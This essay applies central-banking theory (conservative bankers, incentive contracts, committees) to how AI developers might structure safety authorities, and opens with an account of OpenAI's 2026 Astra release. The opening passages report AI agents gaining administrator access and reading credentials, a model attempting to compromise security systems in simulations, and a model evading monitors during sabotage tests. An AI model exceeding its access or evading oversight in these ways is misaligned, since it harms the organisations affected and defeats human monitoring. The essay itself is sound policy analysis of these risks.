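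OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The rest could continue. On 18 August, the company described its two-week training pause and announced changes to the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

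OpenAI released the model without waiting for the rewrite. It restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, both confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and judged the company's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI launched the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. The company drew up new controls in August and paused the work that fell short of them, and it confirmed the Critical rating only after strengthening its protections. If those steps count, it complied. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, points out that the framework still contained no standard for Critical models. The campaign credits OpenAI with slowing down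 and recognising the problem, but argues that it was improvising safeguards "at the moment of need". It also notes that OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and that by September the text was 17 months old. The sudden improvement in Astra's abilities does not explain that delay.

The new safeguards made a difference. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to compromise the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. In a later revision of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*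 (2026), the company added that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Reasonable people could weigh these results differently. The arrangement is weak because OpenAI decided which safeguards would be sufficient when a nearly finished model was waiting for release. If it had set the standard in 2025, outsiders could have compared that standard with the one it applied at launch. A promise to halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards leaves it with what Kydland and Prescott would have called discretion, because it can choose the safeguards later, when it can see how much each one would delay the launch.

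That does not prove that OpenAI chose a lenient standard. Its August changes mostly tightened its practices, at considerable expense, and much of what prompted them was new. OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the evaluations in which its models broke out. Constantin reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed this on underestimating what the model could do.

The pause is also some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction, made in February, that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. But the framework was not the only cause of the pause, and OpenAI had a direct interest in better security. In the July incident, its agents gained administrator access to the company's own systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, according to Not For Private Gain. A model that helped strangers make a biological weapon would mostly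 harm people outside the company. OpenAI's restraint over Astra is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if outsiders bore nearly all the risk.

The legal part of R is uncertain too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the older framework and says it omits, among other things, the promise to stop development at the Critical level. OpenAI's announcement called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But if California can penalise only breaches of the newer document, breaking the promise to halt would cost OpenAI less. The newer commitments are also in dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project that OpenAI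 had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

Since the release, OpenAI has published more about what should replace ad hoc safeguards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the kind of training OpenAI had paused in August. It offered initial guidelines, and OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them. In October, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among developers, combined with government intervention, to control the pace of progress. That is close to Anthropic's argument about rivals, though OpenAI made it after releasing its model. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced assessors from four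 outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from research through to release.

### Telling temptation from learning

A developer that loosens a commitment will usually say it has learned something, but it would have every reason to say this even if it were giving in to temptation. One test is whether anyone could have predicted the change. If a company already expects next year's evidence to favour weaker rules, it should write weaker rules now. Revisions that come only from learning should therefore surprise well-informed people, and they should sometimes make the rules stricter even when that significantly hurts the company. A long series of predictable loosenings would suggest that the company was giving in to temptation.

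Habryka's forecast is evidence that learning does not fully explain Anthropic's rewrite, at least for the security requirement. It does not prove that Anthropic gave in to temptation, because he may have noticed that the requirement was impossible to meet. But an impossible promise can also result from time inconsistency, if a company makes it to gain trust and expects to withdraw it later. Evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed in 2023 would help to settle this.

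Timing provides a second kind of evidence. If developers loosen commitments out of temptation, they should do so shortly before the commitments become burdensome, whereas useful discoveries can come at any point. Karnofsky began to push for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it happened, which supports his account. But he also thought the last chance for a change might come fairly soon, so Anthropic did act before the old commitment became very burdensome. OpenAI's narrow reading of its rules for GPT-5.3-Codex arrived with the model, which looks worse. Even so, developers test their models most heavily just before a launch, so they also learn most then. To rule out this innocent explanation, we would have to check whether inconvenient discoveries changed the rules as often as convenient ones did.

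What replaces the old rule also matters. A developer that drops a useless test but still wants the protection should put the effort it saves into a better one. If the total burden falls with every revision but the estimated danger does not, learning is a less plausible explanation for the changes. Anthropic's new risk reports cover models that only its own staff use, which adds to its work. But a pause would be a greater burden than any amount of reporting, so by this measure the February rewrite lightened the burden considerably.

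The most direct test would be to give the same evidence to qualified people with no stake in the launch and ask whether they would make the same change. They would need the developer's test results, which outsiders seldom see in full. They would also need to judge whether the old safeguard works separately from whether it is worth keeping when rivals have nothing similar. Otherwise, a developer could change a safeguard to keep up with rivals and claim the reason was that it didn't work.

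Developers could make this easier by recording, when they adopt a rule, what it means and which findings would lead them to abandon it. A dated record could also help with disputes over interpretation. OpenAI could show that the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex had not influenced its reading of its rule on internal safeguards if it had a document from before the model existed that gave the rule the same "intended meaning".

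## Handing the decision to someone more cautious

A government that expects to be tempted can give the decision to someone who is harder to tempt. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who puts less weight on employment, relative to inflation, than society does, though the banker should still care about employment to some extent. Economists call such a person a conservative central banker, or a hawk, and call someone who worries more about unemployment a dove.

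### How much caution is best

In the one-period model, suppose the government gives the choice of inflation to a banker who has the same output target k, but a weight λ′ in place of society's λ. The public knows this when it agrees on wages. The same steps as before then give

π = λ′k − λ′ε/(1 + λ′)

y = ε/(1 + λ′).

The inflation bias is now λ′k, so a banker with half of society's weight on output halves the bias. But this banker also does less to cushion shocks. Society still judges the results by its own λ, and its expected loss, when the shocks have variance σ², is

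E(L) = ½λk² + ½λ′²k² + ½σ²(λ + λ′²)/(1 + λ′)².

The first term is the loss from missing the output target, the second comes from the inflation bias and the third from the shocks. The table uses λ = 0.5 and k = 4, as before, and a shock variance of 9, so a typical shock moves output by about 3%.

| Banker's weight λ′ | Average inflation | Output after a shock of −3 | Loss from the bias | Loss from shocks | Total expected loss |
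|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.14 | 0.56 | −2.63 | 0.16 | 1.80 | 5.96 |
| 0.25 | 1 | −2.4 | 0.50 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| 0.5 (same as society) | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1.50 | 7.50 |

Each total includes the loss of 4 from the missed output target. A banker who ignores output is better than one who shares society's preferences, but a banker with a λ′ of 0.25 is slightly better still. The best λ′ is about 0.14.

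The best λ′ lies between zero and λ for any positive k and σ². A banker who shares society's λ already responds to shocks as society would like, so making the banker slightly more cautious does almost no harm to that response, while even a small change lowers the bias. Giving a banker with a λ′ of zero a little concern for output creates only a tiny loss from inflation, while even a little cushioning of shocks is useful. Larger shocks call for less caution. If a typical shock were 6%, the best λ′ would be about 0.26. *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a 1986 conference paper by Rogoff, gives the example of a country that needs surprise inflation to reduce its debts and pay for a war, which a banker who cared only about inflation would refuse to create.

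Rogoff's banker is still tempted to inflate, since k has not changed. A banker with society's λ and a k of zero, the kind Blinder described, would do better than any hawk, with an expected loss of 5.5. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, found a reason to want a hawk even when the government can set the banker's employment target. In their model, wage-setters learn something about the shock before they sign contracts. Wages already allow for that part, so responding to it makes inflation vary without steadying output, and a hawk responds less.

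### A cautious head of a safety authority

For a safety authority, λ is the weight given to a launch's benefits relative to its possible harm, and k is the extra gain that tempts the developer to launch too early. The developer can reduce k for the authority's head by ensuring that the head owns no shares and earns no bonus from the launch. Eliminating k is harder, because the head may also want to please colleagues or see the company succeed. A head who gives more weight to harm than the developer does can offset the remaining temptation.

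The shock is anything that changes which decision is best after the developer has written its safety framework. For example, attackers may start exploiting a flaw in widely used software that the new model could help defenders fix. A threshold may turn out to be mistaken, so that a model crosses it without being dangerous. Or a rival may release a similar model.

Suppose an ordinary launch would bring society benefits of 3 and expected harm of 4, in arbitrary units. Society would want to wait, but a developer that counts only half the harm would launch. If an attack on widely used software then raised the benefits to 6, society would want the launch. A decision-maker who counts harm at 1.25 times its size would put it at 5 and get both decisions right. One who counts it double would put it at 8 and block both launches, so society would lose a net benefit of 2 in the emergency.

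A head who weighted harm exactly as society does would also get both decisions right, but by a smaller margin. If months of lobbying led each head to discount the harm by 30%, this head would put the harm at 2.8 in the ordinary case and approve the launch. The head who started by weighting harm at 1.25 times society's level would put it at 3.5 and still refuse.

Extra caution does more harm here than in Rogoff's model. A hawkish central banker does not lower average output, because wages adjust, but no similar adjustment makes up for a delayed launch. Security teams go without the tool for another month, and some customers move to a developer with weaker safeguards. If the head blocks too many launches that later look harmless, executives will find it easier to justify taking back the power to block them. A developer therefore has less reason than a government to want a head who is much more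 cautious than society. It should still want one who is more cautious than its executives, because the executives do not bear most of the harm a launch can cause.

### Telling real caution from a pose

If the mandate were precise enough, the head's preferences would hardly matter. Blinder (2005), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, says that a team of "Keynesian dentists" could in principle carry out the Bank of England's instructions, because the Chancellor has already chosen the goal. He contrasts this with the Federal Reserve, whose instructions to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment leave its policymakers room to disagree. A safety authority told to ensure that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk would have at least as much room. In the long grey zone that Karnofsky described, when tests show neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe, the head's attitude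 to risk could determine the decision.

The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected to Rogoff's proposal on the grounds that the public can never be certain what a central banker wants. Rogoff replied that it is enough for the public to sort candidates into groups with different odds of being hawks. He suggested looking at their career choices, their past statements and whether their friends are bankers. Their experience of inflation seems to matter as well. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021), in *The making of hawks and doves*, studied everyone who had sat on the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee since 1951 and found that the inflation they had lived through helped to predict their votes.

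Academic distinction is a poor guide to who will be cautious in office. Blinder (2007) points out in *On the Design of Monetary Policy Committees* that a rule of appointing only accomplished research economists would have excluded Paul Volcker, who brought down American inflation in the 1980s. The same rule would have admitted Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve for most of the inflationary 1970s. Likewise, a candidate can publish excellent research on AI risk and still give in to pressure when a launch is at stake.

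Anyone who wants to run a safety authority has a reason to sound worried about AI, so statements made while applying for the job are weak evidence. Having delayed a product at some personal sacrifice, or resigned over a decision they opposed, is stronger evidence of a candidate's caution. A developer should also look for launches the candidate approved when the evidence was good, because someone who has only ever said no may be the equivalent of a banker with a λ′ of zero. It could ask candidates to rule on several past launches, using only what was known at the time, and to explain what would have changed their minds.

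Good behaviour in the job can also mislead. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, model a committee of two members who serve overlapping two-period terms. Hawks always vote for zero inflation. Doves would like to inflate, but in their first period they often vote like hawks, because the public will expect less inflation later if it takes them for hawks. They vote differently from hawks in that period only when a shock is so large that responding to it is worth more to them than their reputation.

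Bank of England votes fit this account. Hansen and McMahon (2016), in *First Impressions Matter*, estimated how much evidence of inflationary pressure each committee member needed before voting for the higher of two interest rates. Members needed more evidence as veterans than as newcomers, and the change was larger for doves. The estimates allow for changes in members' beliefs about the economy and in their skill at reading it, so growing experience is a less likely explanation. The early toughness also reduced mistakes in simulations. Over five years, a committee whose newcomers behaved this way averaged 4.0 wrong decisions, compared with 6.3 for one whose newcomers did not.

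In Mihov and Sibert's model, doves stop posing as hawks when shocks are large, which helps society because flexibility is most valuable then. In an AI company, a large shock could be a real emergency, but it could also be the most profitable launch in the company's history. A head who privately favours launching might hold up several minor releases, earn a reputation for toughness and then approve the one that mattered. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to how a head handles releases that are expensive to delay than to how often the head says no.

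The developer's own motives also complicate the choice. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) argue in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank* that a government seeking re-election will appoint a hawk, even one more hawkish than is good for society, and then press for looser policy before the vote. Ronald Reagan publicly supported Volcker and reappointed him in 1983, but he and his team had pressed Volcker at least once not to raise rates before the 1982 midterm elections. A developer could similarly appoint someone known for caution to win trust, then lobby that person before each launch. In the model, a hawkish central bank also makes voters more tolerant of incompetent governments, because it limits the inflation those governments cause. A respected safety head might likewise lead outsiders to scrutinize the rest of the company less.

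Appointers could commit to a better choice by giving up some control over it. In *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, Romer and Romer proposed that politicians choose a board of trustees, which would then select the central bank's policymakers. Mihov and Sibert think a government can at least choose where to recruit, for example from finance if it wants hawks and from manufacturing if it wants doves. A developer could similarly recruit from hospitals, aviation regulators or computer security teams, without knowing exactly how cautious any candidate is.

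### One head or several

A developer that finds the right person can still lose them. In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. It described the change as part of a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also reported that one executive would run both areas. The following month, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained.

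This doesn't show that anyone pushed Heidecke out or wore him down. But whoever takes over both jobs has a higher k than someone responsible for safety alone, because they also have to answer for research progress, so a company can raise k with one appointment.

A committee slows down a developer that wants to appoint compliant decision-makers. If five members serve five-year terms and one seat comes up each year, the developer has to wait for its third appointment to get a majority, unless members resign. Blinder (2005) credits Christopher Waller with showing in 1992 how staggered terms moderate political influence when two parties bargain over appointments. Blinder also cites a survey that found committees at 79 of 88 central banks.

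Voting also limits the damage from an extreme appointee in either direction. Suppose the government cannot tell whether a candidate's λ′ is 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and each is equally likely. With a single banker, society's expected loss is the average of the three totals in the table, or 6.62. A committee with one member of each type would adopt the middle member's policy by majority vote, and the loss would be 6.12. A real committee might contain three hawks or three doves, but that is less likely than a single banker being a hawk or a dove.

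The same reasoning applies to members who give in to pressure. If each of five members has a 30% chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance that a majority does is about 16%. But if each has a 60% chance, the chance for a majority rises to 68%, and the developer would be better off with one head. The members are also unlikely to give in independently, because the same executives would be lobbying all five about the same launch.

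Experiments suggest that groups have other advantages. Blinder and John Morgan had students at Princeton and Berkeley set interest rates in a simulated economy. Groups made fewer mistakes than individuals and did not need more data before acting. A designated leader did not improve their results, and groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. However, the students had a clear score to maximise, and nobody was lobbying them. Blinder attributes much of the advantage of real committees to members who think about problems in different ways, which is a reason not to staff a safety authority entirely with machine-learning researchers.

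Sibert (2006), in *Central Banking by Committee*, is less optimistic. She cites research in which people put in less effort as groups grew, unless others could identify and evaluate their contributions, and in which discussion made groups more extreme. She concludes that the ideal committee may not have many more than five members. Blinder doubts that rate-setters shirk, since voting on rates is usually their most important duty, but he takes the danger of group-think seriously.

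A strong chair can also turn a committee back into a single decision-maker. In February 1994, most of the Federal Reserve's committee wanted to raise rates by half a percentage point. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, insisted on a quarter of a point and a unanimous vote, and Blinder reports that Greenspan got both. If a developer's chief executive chaired its safety authority, the other members might have just as little influence.

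The Federal Reserve's decisions in 2026 show how hard it can be to separate the chair's influence from the committee's. President Trump, who wanted lower rates, chose Kevin Warsh as chairman. Warsh faced unusually many dissents in his first two meetings (Burns, 2026, *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*). In September, the committee voted unanimously for the first increase in three years (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). Trump may have misjudged Warsh, or Warsh may have changed his mind as the economy changed or seen that his colleagues would outvote him. In October, the committee held rates steady six days before the midterm elections. Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump had tried to fire, and Beth Hammack, who heads the Cleveland Fed, wanted another increase (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*).

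Long terms make members harder to replace, but they have drawbacks. Waller and Walsh (1996), in *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, found that terms can be too long if society's preferences shift permanently. Lindner (2000), in *Long term appointment of central bankers*, found that longer terms bring moderation but may leave a board out of touch with voters. AI also changes faster than monetary policy, so a member chosen for expertise in today's models could be out of date within a few years. Members of the Federal Reserve's board can serve for 14 years, but on a safety authority a term of four or five years would already outlast many launches, and staggering the terms would bring in new expertise every year.

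## Contracts that reward or dismiss the head of the authority

A government that cannot find the right central banker could appoint someone with ordinary views and change what that person gains from inflation. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that a contract based only on the inflation rate can remove the inflation bias without weakening the response to shocks. New Zealand had a similar arrangement from 1990, under which its central bank governor could lose the job for missing an inflation target.

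### A penalty for each point of inflation

Suppose the government appoints a banker with the same λ and k as society, and imposes a penalty of t for each percentage point of inflation. The penalty could be money or anything else the banker dislikes, measured in the same units as the loss L. The banker now minimises L + tπ. Setting the derivative with respect to π equal to zero gives

π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) + t = 0.

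On average π equals πᵉ and ε is zero, so the public expects

πᵉ = λk − t.

A penalty of t = λk brings expected inflation down to zero. Putting this back into the equations gives

π = −λε/(1 + λ)

y = ε/(1 + λ).

Output is the same as under discretion, so the banker still cushions shocks as much as society would like.

In the worked example, λk is 2. When the public expects zero inflation, the first bit of surprise inflation reduces the banker's loss at a rate of 2 per point, because it raises output. A penalty of 2 per point of inflation cancels that gain. A shock that would lower output makes extra output more valuable but leaves the penalty per point unchanged, so the banker still responds to the shock. The table compares this contract with the arrangements in the previous section, again with a shock variance of 9.

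| Arrangement | Average inflation | Output after a shock of −3 | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's λ, no contract | 2 | −2 | 7.50 |
| Best hawk (λ′ of about 0.14) | 0.56 | −2.63 | 5.96 |
| Banker with society's λ, penalty of 2 per point | 0 | −2 | 5.50 |

The banker earns a bonus when inflation is negative, such as after a favourable shock. Since inflation averages zero, the penalties and bonuses cancel out over time. But the government has to set the right rate. A penalty of 1 per point would leave average inflation at 1%, and a penalty of 3 would push it to −1%.

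Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini generalised the result in 1993. However, Walsh warns in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995) that such a simple contract is ideal only if the banker shares society's preferences. If the banker is a hawk with a λ′ of 0.25, a penalty of 1 would remove the bias, but output would still fall by 2.4% after the shock. In more realistic models, the best penalty also varies with the state of the economy.

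*Optimal Inflation Targets, "Conservative" Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson, 1997) shows that an inflation target can replace the penalty if the government sets it below the rate it wants. Suppose the government wants 2% inflation and the bias is 2 points. If it tells the bank to aim for zero, the bias raises average inflation to 2%. This is mathematically the same as Walsh's contract. Replacing ½π² in the banker's loss with ½(π + λk)² adds Walsh's penalty, λkπ, and a constant that does not affect the banker's choice.

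In the 1995 working-paper version, Svensson acknowledges that banks may exceed inflation targets on average and that the public may not fully believe the targets, but he considers them much easier to implement than contracts. If high unemployment tends to persist, both a fixed target and a fixed penalty remove only the average inflation bias. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, finds that the contract does better than the target when the government is unsure of the banker's preferences.

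A developer could copy Svensson's idea by telling its safety authority to accept a 1% chance of a serious failure when it would tolerate 2%, expecting commercial pressure to push the risk up to 2%. But outsiders who noticed the 2% risk would reasonably think the developer had broken its promise.

### New Zealand's agreement with its governor

New Zealand's inflation averaged over 12% a year from 1973 to 1985 (Walsh 1996, *Accountability in Practice*). Robert Muldoon was both prime minister and finance minister for part of that time, and many people thought he used monetary policy for short-term political ends. Donald Brash, the central bank governor from 1988, recalled that Muldoon's successor as finance minister, Roger Douglas, asked officials for a way of "Muldoon-proofing" monetary policy (Levy 1999, *Interview with Donald Brash*). The resulting Act of 1989 made stable prices the only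 objective of monetary policy and gave the governor sole responsibility for achieving it.

The Act also required the finance minister and the governor to publish a Policy Targets Agreement. The first, printed in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), set a target of 0 to 2% inflation by December 1992. The two sides could revise the target after certain events, such as a change in sales tax or an outbreak of livestock disease, but not because wages had risen. Brash was surprised that the agreement was with him and not with the Reserve Bank. According to McDermott and Williams's *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (2018), the minister explained that the government could not realistically fire the Bank or its board, but it could fire him.

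Officials considered linking Brash's pay to inflation but decided against it because unemployment usually rises while inflation is coming down, so he might have collected a six-figure bonus just as unemployment peaked. They relied instead on the threat of dismissal for "inadequate performance". In theory, this threat can work as well as Walsh's penalty. A government may be privately glad that its banker created some surprise inflation, but it loses nothing by firing that banker if an equally good replacement is available.

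The threat of dismissal was first tested in 1995, when inflation on the Reserve Bank's preferred measure reached 2.2% in the year to June, after bad weather raised fruit and vegetable prices by about 40% in a month. Inflation was slightly too high again throughout 1996, ending the year at 2.4%. Each time, the minister wrote publicly to the Bank's non-executive directors to ask whether Brash's performance had been adequate. The directors considered how he had made his decisions as well as the result, and supported him. He kept his job, but they recommended lower pay than they might otherwise have.

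Inflation on the ordinary consumer price index reached 4.6% in mid-1995. The Reserve Bank wanted the public to judge it by "underlying" inflation, which it calculated itself by leaving out certain price changes. It had a good reason, because the ordinary index included mortgage interest and raising interest rates to fight inflation pushed that index up. But *New Zealand* (1997), a study in the New York Fed's *Economic Policy Review*, describes the Bank's control over the measure used to judge it as a serious weakness. Walsh thinks the Bank stayed credible because it had already kept ordinary inflation within the range for several years.

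A new coalition government widened the inflation target range to 0–3% in December 1996. Walsh (1995), in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, had predicted that a government able to renegotiate would set the threshold for dismissal too high, leaving some of the inflation bias in place. The wider range fits that prediction, but there was also a technical case for it, because keeping inflation within a two-point range in a small, open economy had required large swings in interest rates and the exchange rate.

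The contract's effect on inflation is hard to determine. Underlying inflation had already fallen from almost 17% in early 1985 to about 5% by the time Brash signed the first agreement. Surveys reviewed by Walsh suggest that people lowered their expectations only after inflation had fallen, although Michael Hutchison found that the public's forecasts moved closer to the Bank's after the Act. The breaches led Brash to aim for the middle of the range, whereas he had previously tolerated forecasts of 1.8 or 1.9%.

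McDermott and Williams count 13 agreements between 1990 and 2018. In April 2019, legal responsibility for monetary policy moved from the governor alone to a committee, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement*. The same reform added an employment objective, as Kendall and Ratcliffe describe in *Monetary policy strategy in New Zealand*. Both changes make a contract like Brash's harder to apply, because a governor can blame a missed inflation target on colleagues' votes or on the employment objective.

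### What a safety contract could measure

New Zealand could judge its central bank governor against an inflation figure. An AI developer has no comparable figure for safety, and paying the head of its safety authority for the parts it can measure may make the other parts worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom found in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when some tasks in a job are hard to measure, a strong reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the others, and a fixed salary can be better than any bonus.

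Suppose a safety head has four weeks before a launch to divide between running known tests and looking for dangers that no test covers. Each area starts with an expected harm of 8, and each week of work halves the remaining harm in that area. A head on a fixed salary who spends two weeks on each reduces the total from 16 to 4. A head with a bonus for completing known tests might spend all four weeks on them, which would leave an expected harm of 0.5 in the tested area and 8 in the other, for a total of 8.5.

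The head's job is to prevent incidents, but cutting their pay for each recorded incident would give them a reason to record fewer. This would reward leaving monitors off, as OpenAI did in the evaluations that led to its July 2026 incident. Serious incidents are also rare, so the penalty for one would have to be very large. If approving a doubtful launch is worth $100,000 to the head in goodwill and career prospects, and one such launch in 50 causes a serious incident, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to deter the head from approving it. Few candidates could pay that much, and even fewer would sign a contract that required it.

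If the head's pay depends on how well models do in safety tests, the head can choose easier tests or let engineers train the safeguards on the test questions. The developer could instead penalise the head for dangers that the tests missed and outsiders found after launch. The head would then best avoid penalties by blocking nearly every model, because nobody learns whether a blocked model would have caused harm.

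Outside reviewers can catch some of this if the head does not choose them or decide what they see. OpenAI's embedded assessors, for example, could supply evidence about the work of its safety staff. But if their findings reduced the head's pay, the head would want to steer them away from the weakest systems. Reviewers who hope to be invited back may also judge their host leniently. A board could reduce both problems by appointing reviewers for a fixed period and guaranteeing their access. It could also ask them to judge, as New Zealand's directors did, whether the head's decisions made sense given what was known at the time.

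Inflation today mostly reflects decisions made a year or more ago, so Walsh suggested in 1996, following Svensson, that the public should judge a central bank partly by its inflation forecasts, which give an earlier signal. A safety head could similarly state before each launch how likely it is that outside testers will get around the safeguards within 90 days. The developer would record the result as 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail, and set the penalty at the squared difference between forecast and result. Under this rule, the head minimizes the expected penalty by reporting their true estimate. A head who believes the chance is 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21 if they forecast 30%, and 0.25 if they forecast 10%.

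However, this contract rewards accurate forecasts rather than caution. The head could correctly predict that the safeguards will fail and approve the launch anyway. A head who chooses the questions can also pick ones with obvious answers. If the head blocks a launch, there is no result to score the forecast against. A record of forecasts would therefore be more useful for deciding whether to reappoint the head than for calculating a bonus.

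The head of the authority should not choose the measure of their own performance, even if they understand the work best. In a version of Rogoff's model, Walsh found that a central banker who could choose her own performance measure would base it entirely on inflation, however much society cared about unemployment. Even a hawkish central banker is tempted to inflate, so she benefits from being held to a standard more hawkish than her own preferences. The head of an AI safety authority might similarly choose a measure that ignores the losses from delaying a useful model.

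Walsh recommends weak incentives, perhaps with some limits on the central bank's freedom, when policy has several goals and performance is hard to measure. That advice seems right for a safety authority. A good salary, a fixed term and outside reviews of the head's decisions would do less harm than a large bonus tied to any of these measures.

### Shares and deferred pay

AI companies commonly pay senior staff partly in shares, which can make a safety head's incentives worse. Suppose the head holds shares worth $10 million and a launch would raise their price by 5%. Approving the launch is worth $500,000 to the head. If there is a 2% chance that the launch later causes a disaster that halves the share price, the expected loss is only about $100,000. Making the head keep the shares for five years exposes them to this loss, but they can still expect to gain about $400,000. The share price also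 leaves out most of the harm to people outside the company.

Deferred cash is better because its value does not rise with a launch. The developer could hold back part of the head's salary for several years and cancel it if a review finds that the head hid evidence or approved a launch recklessly. This works only if somebody discovers the problem before the salary is paid.

Dealing with the head's gain from launching may be easier than measuring the harm. Chortareas and Miller (2006), in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, mention their earlier finding that a contract based on output can also eliminate the inflation bias. In the one-period model, a penalty of λk for each point of output has the same effect as Walsh's penalty on inflation, because each point of surprise inflation produces a point of output. A developer can measure its revenue from a launch far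 more easily than the launch's effect on safety. It could rule out shares and launch bonuses for the head, and also cut the head's pay after each launch to offset pressure from colleagues. But too large a cut would give the head a reason to block every launch.

According to Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Anthropic has applied part of this idea to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company. But the pay of the executives who usually make the company's launch decisions matters more. Caputo noted that OpenAI's framework at the time let the company's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and listed no protections against removing its members. He proposed adding such protections, having the board ratify appointments, and paying for safety work from a fund that did not depend on the company's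 growth.

Outsiders assessing a safety head's incentives would need to know whether launches raise the value of the head's shares or bonuses, who sets the head's pay, and who can dismiss the head and on what grounds. A developer could publish these terms without revealing anything about its models.

Money may have little influence on some heads of an authority. Chortareas and Miller argue that a central banker who took the job for its prestige and the later earnings it leads to has no reason to respond to a penalty in the contract. Someone who joined a safety authority out of conviction might also ignore a bonus, but would probably still care about being dismissed.

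### Who would enforce the contract

McCallum objected in 1995 that a contract of this kind only moves the original problem from the central bank to the government, which has to enforce the penalty. In the worked example, a government that privately waives the penalty once wages are agreed gains 1.33, the same as a government that breaks its own promise. The banker is better off too, so neither will insist on the contract. Similarly, a developer that wants to launch has little reason to punish a safety head for allowing the launch.

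Walsh answers that a government usually loses more by changing an institution than by changing a policy, especially if it needs a supermajority or has to announce the change. In the example, the contract would hold if the government lost more by waiving the penalty than the 1.33 it gains. The contract is therefore useful only if the government loses more by breaking it than by breaking the original promise. David Caygill, the minister who took New Zealand's Act through parliament, thought the Act's main strength was that a government could change the target but, as Brash put Caygill's argument, had to do so "on the table, not under the table".

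A developer could undo a penalty unnoticed, for example by cancelling a safety head's deferred pay and then offering them a generous consulting contract. To make this harder, the developer could place the deferred pay with an outside trustee and let a panel it does not appoint decide whether the head has forfeited it. The forfeited money could go to a fund for people harmed by AI systems, whose managers would have a reason to object if the developer and the head agreed to ignore the contract.

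Dismissal needs even more care, because the developer will be most tempted to use it against a head who blocks launches. The contract should allow dismissal for concealing test results or repeatedly ignoring evidence, but not for blocking a launch in good faith. New Zealand's practice of publishing both the minister's question and the directors' reply would also help. A developer would then have to explain publicly what its safety head had done wrong if it wanted to remove them, or why it kept them after a reckless launch.

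Pressure on the budget can also lead the head to resign. Adrian Orr, a later governor of New Zealand's central bank, resigned abruptly in March 2025. The Bank initially called this a personal decision, but Palmer, in *Minister rejected advice to remove RBNZ governor from board*, reports that it followed disagreements about the Bank's funding and concerns raised by board members. Around 1990, under Brash, the Bank objected to a proposal that it negotiate its income with the minister every year, and obtained a five-year agreement instead. A safety authority would similarly need its staff and computing time guaranteed for long enough that the developer could not cut either because the authority had blocked a launch.

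## Why reputation needs outcomes that people can see

New Zealand tried to make its promise of low inflation believable with a contract that put its central bank governor's job at risk. But a government that deals with the same public year after year may keep its word without such a contract, because if it breaks one promise, people may not believe the next.

### What a broken promise costs

Barro and Gordon added reputation to their model in their second 1983 paper. They assume that people believe the government's announcement as long as last period's inflation matched their expectations. If inflation surprises them, people expect the discretionary rate for one period and then trust the government again.

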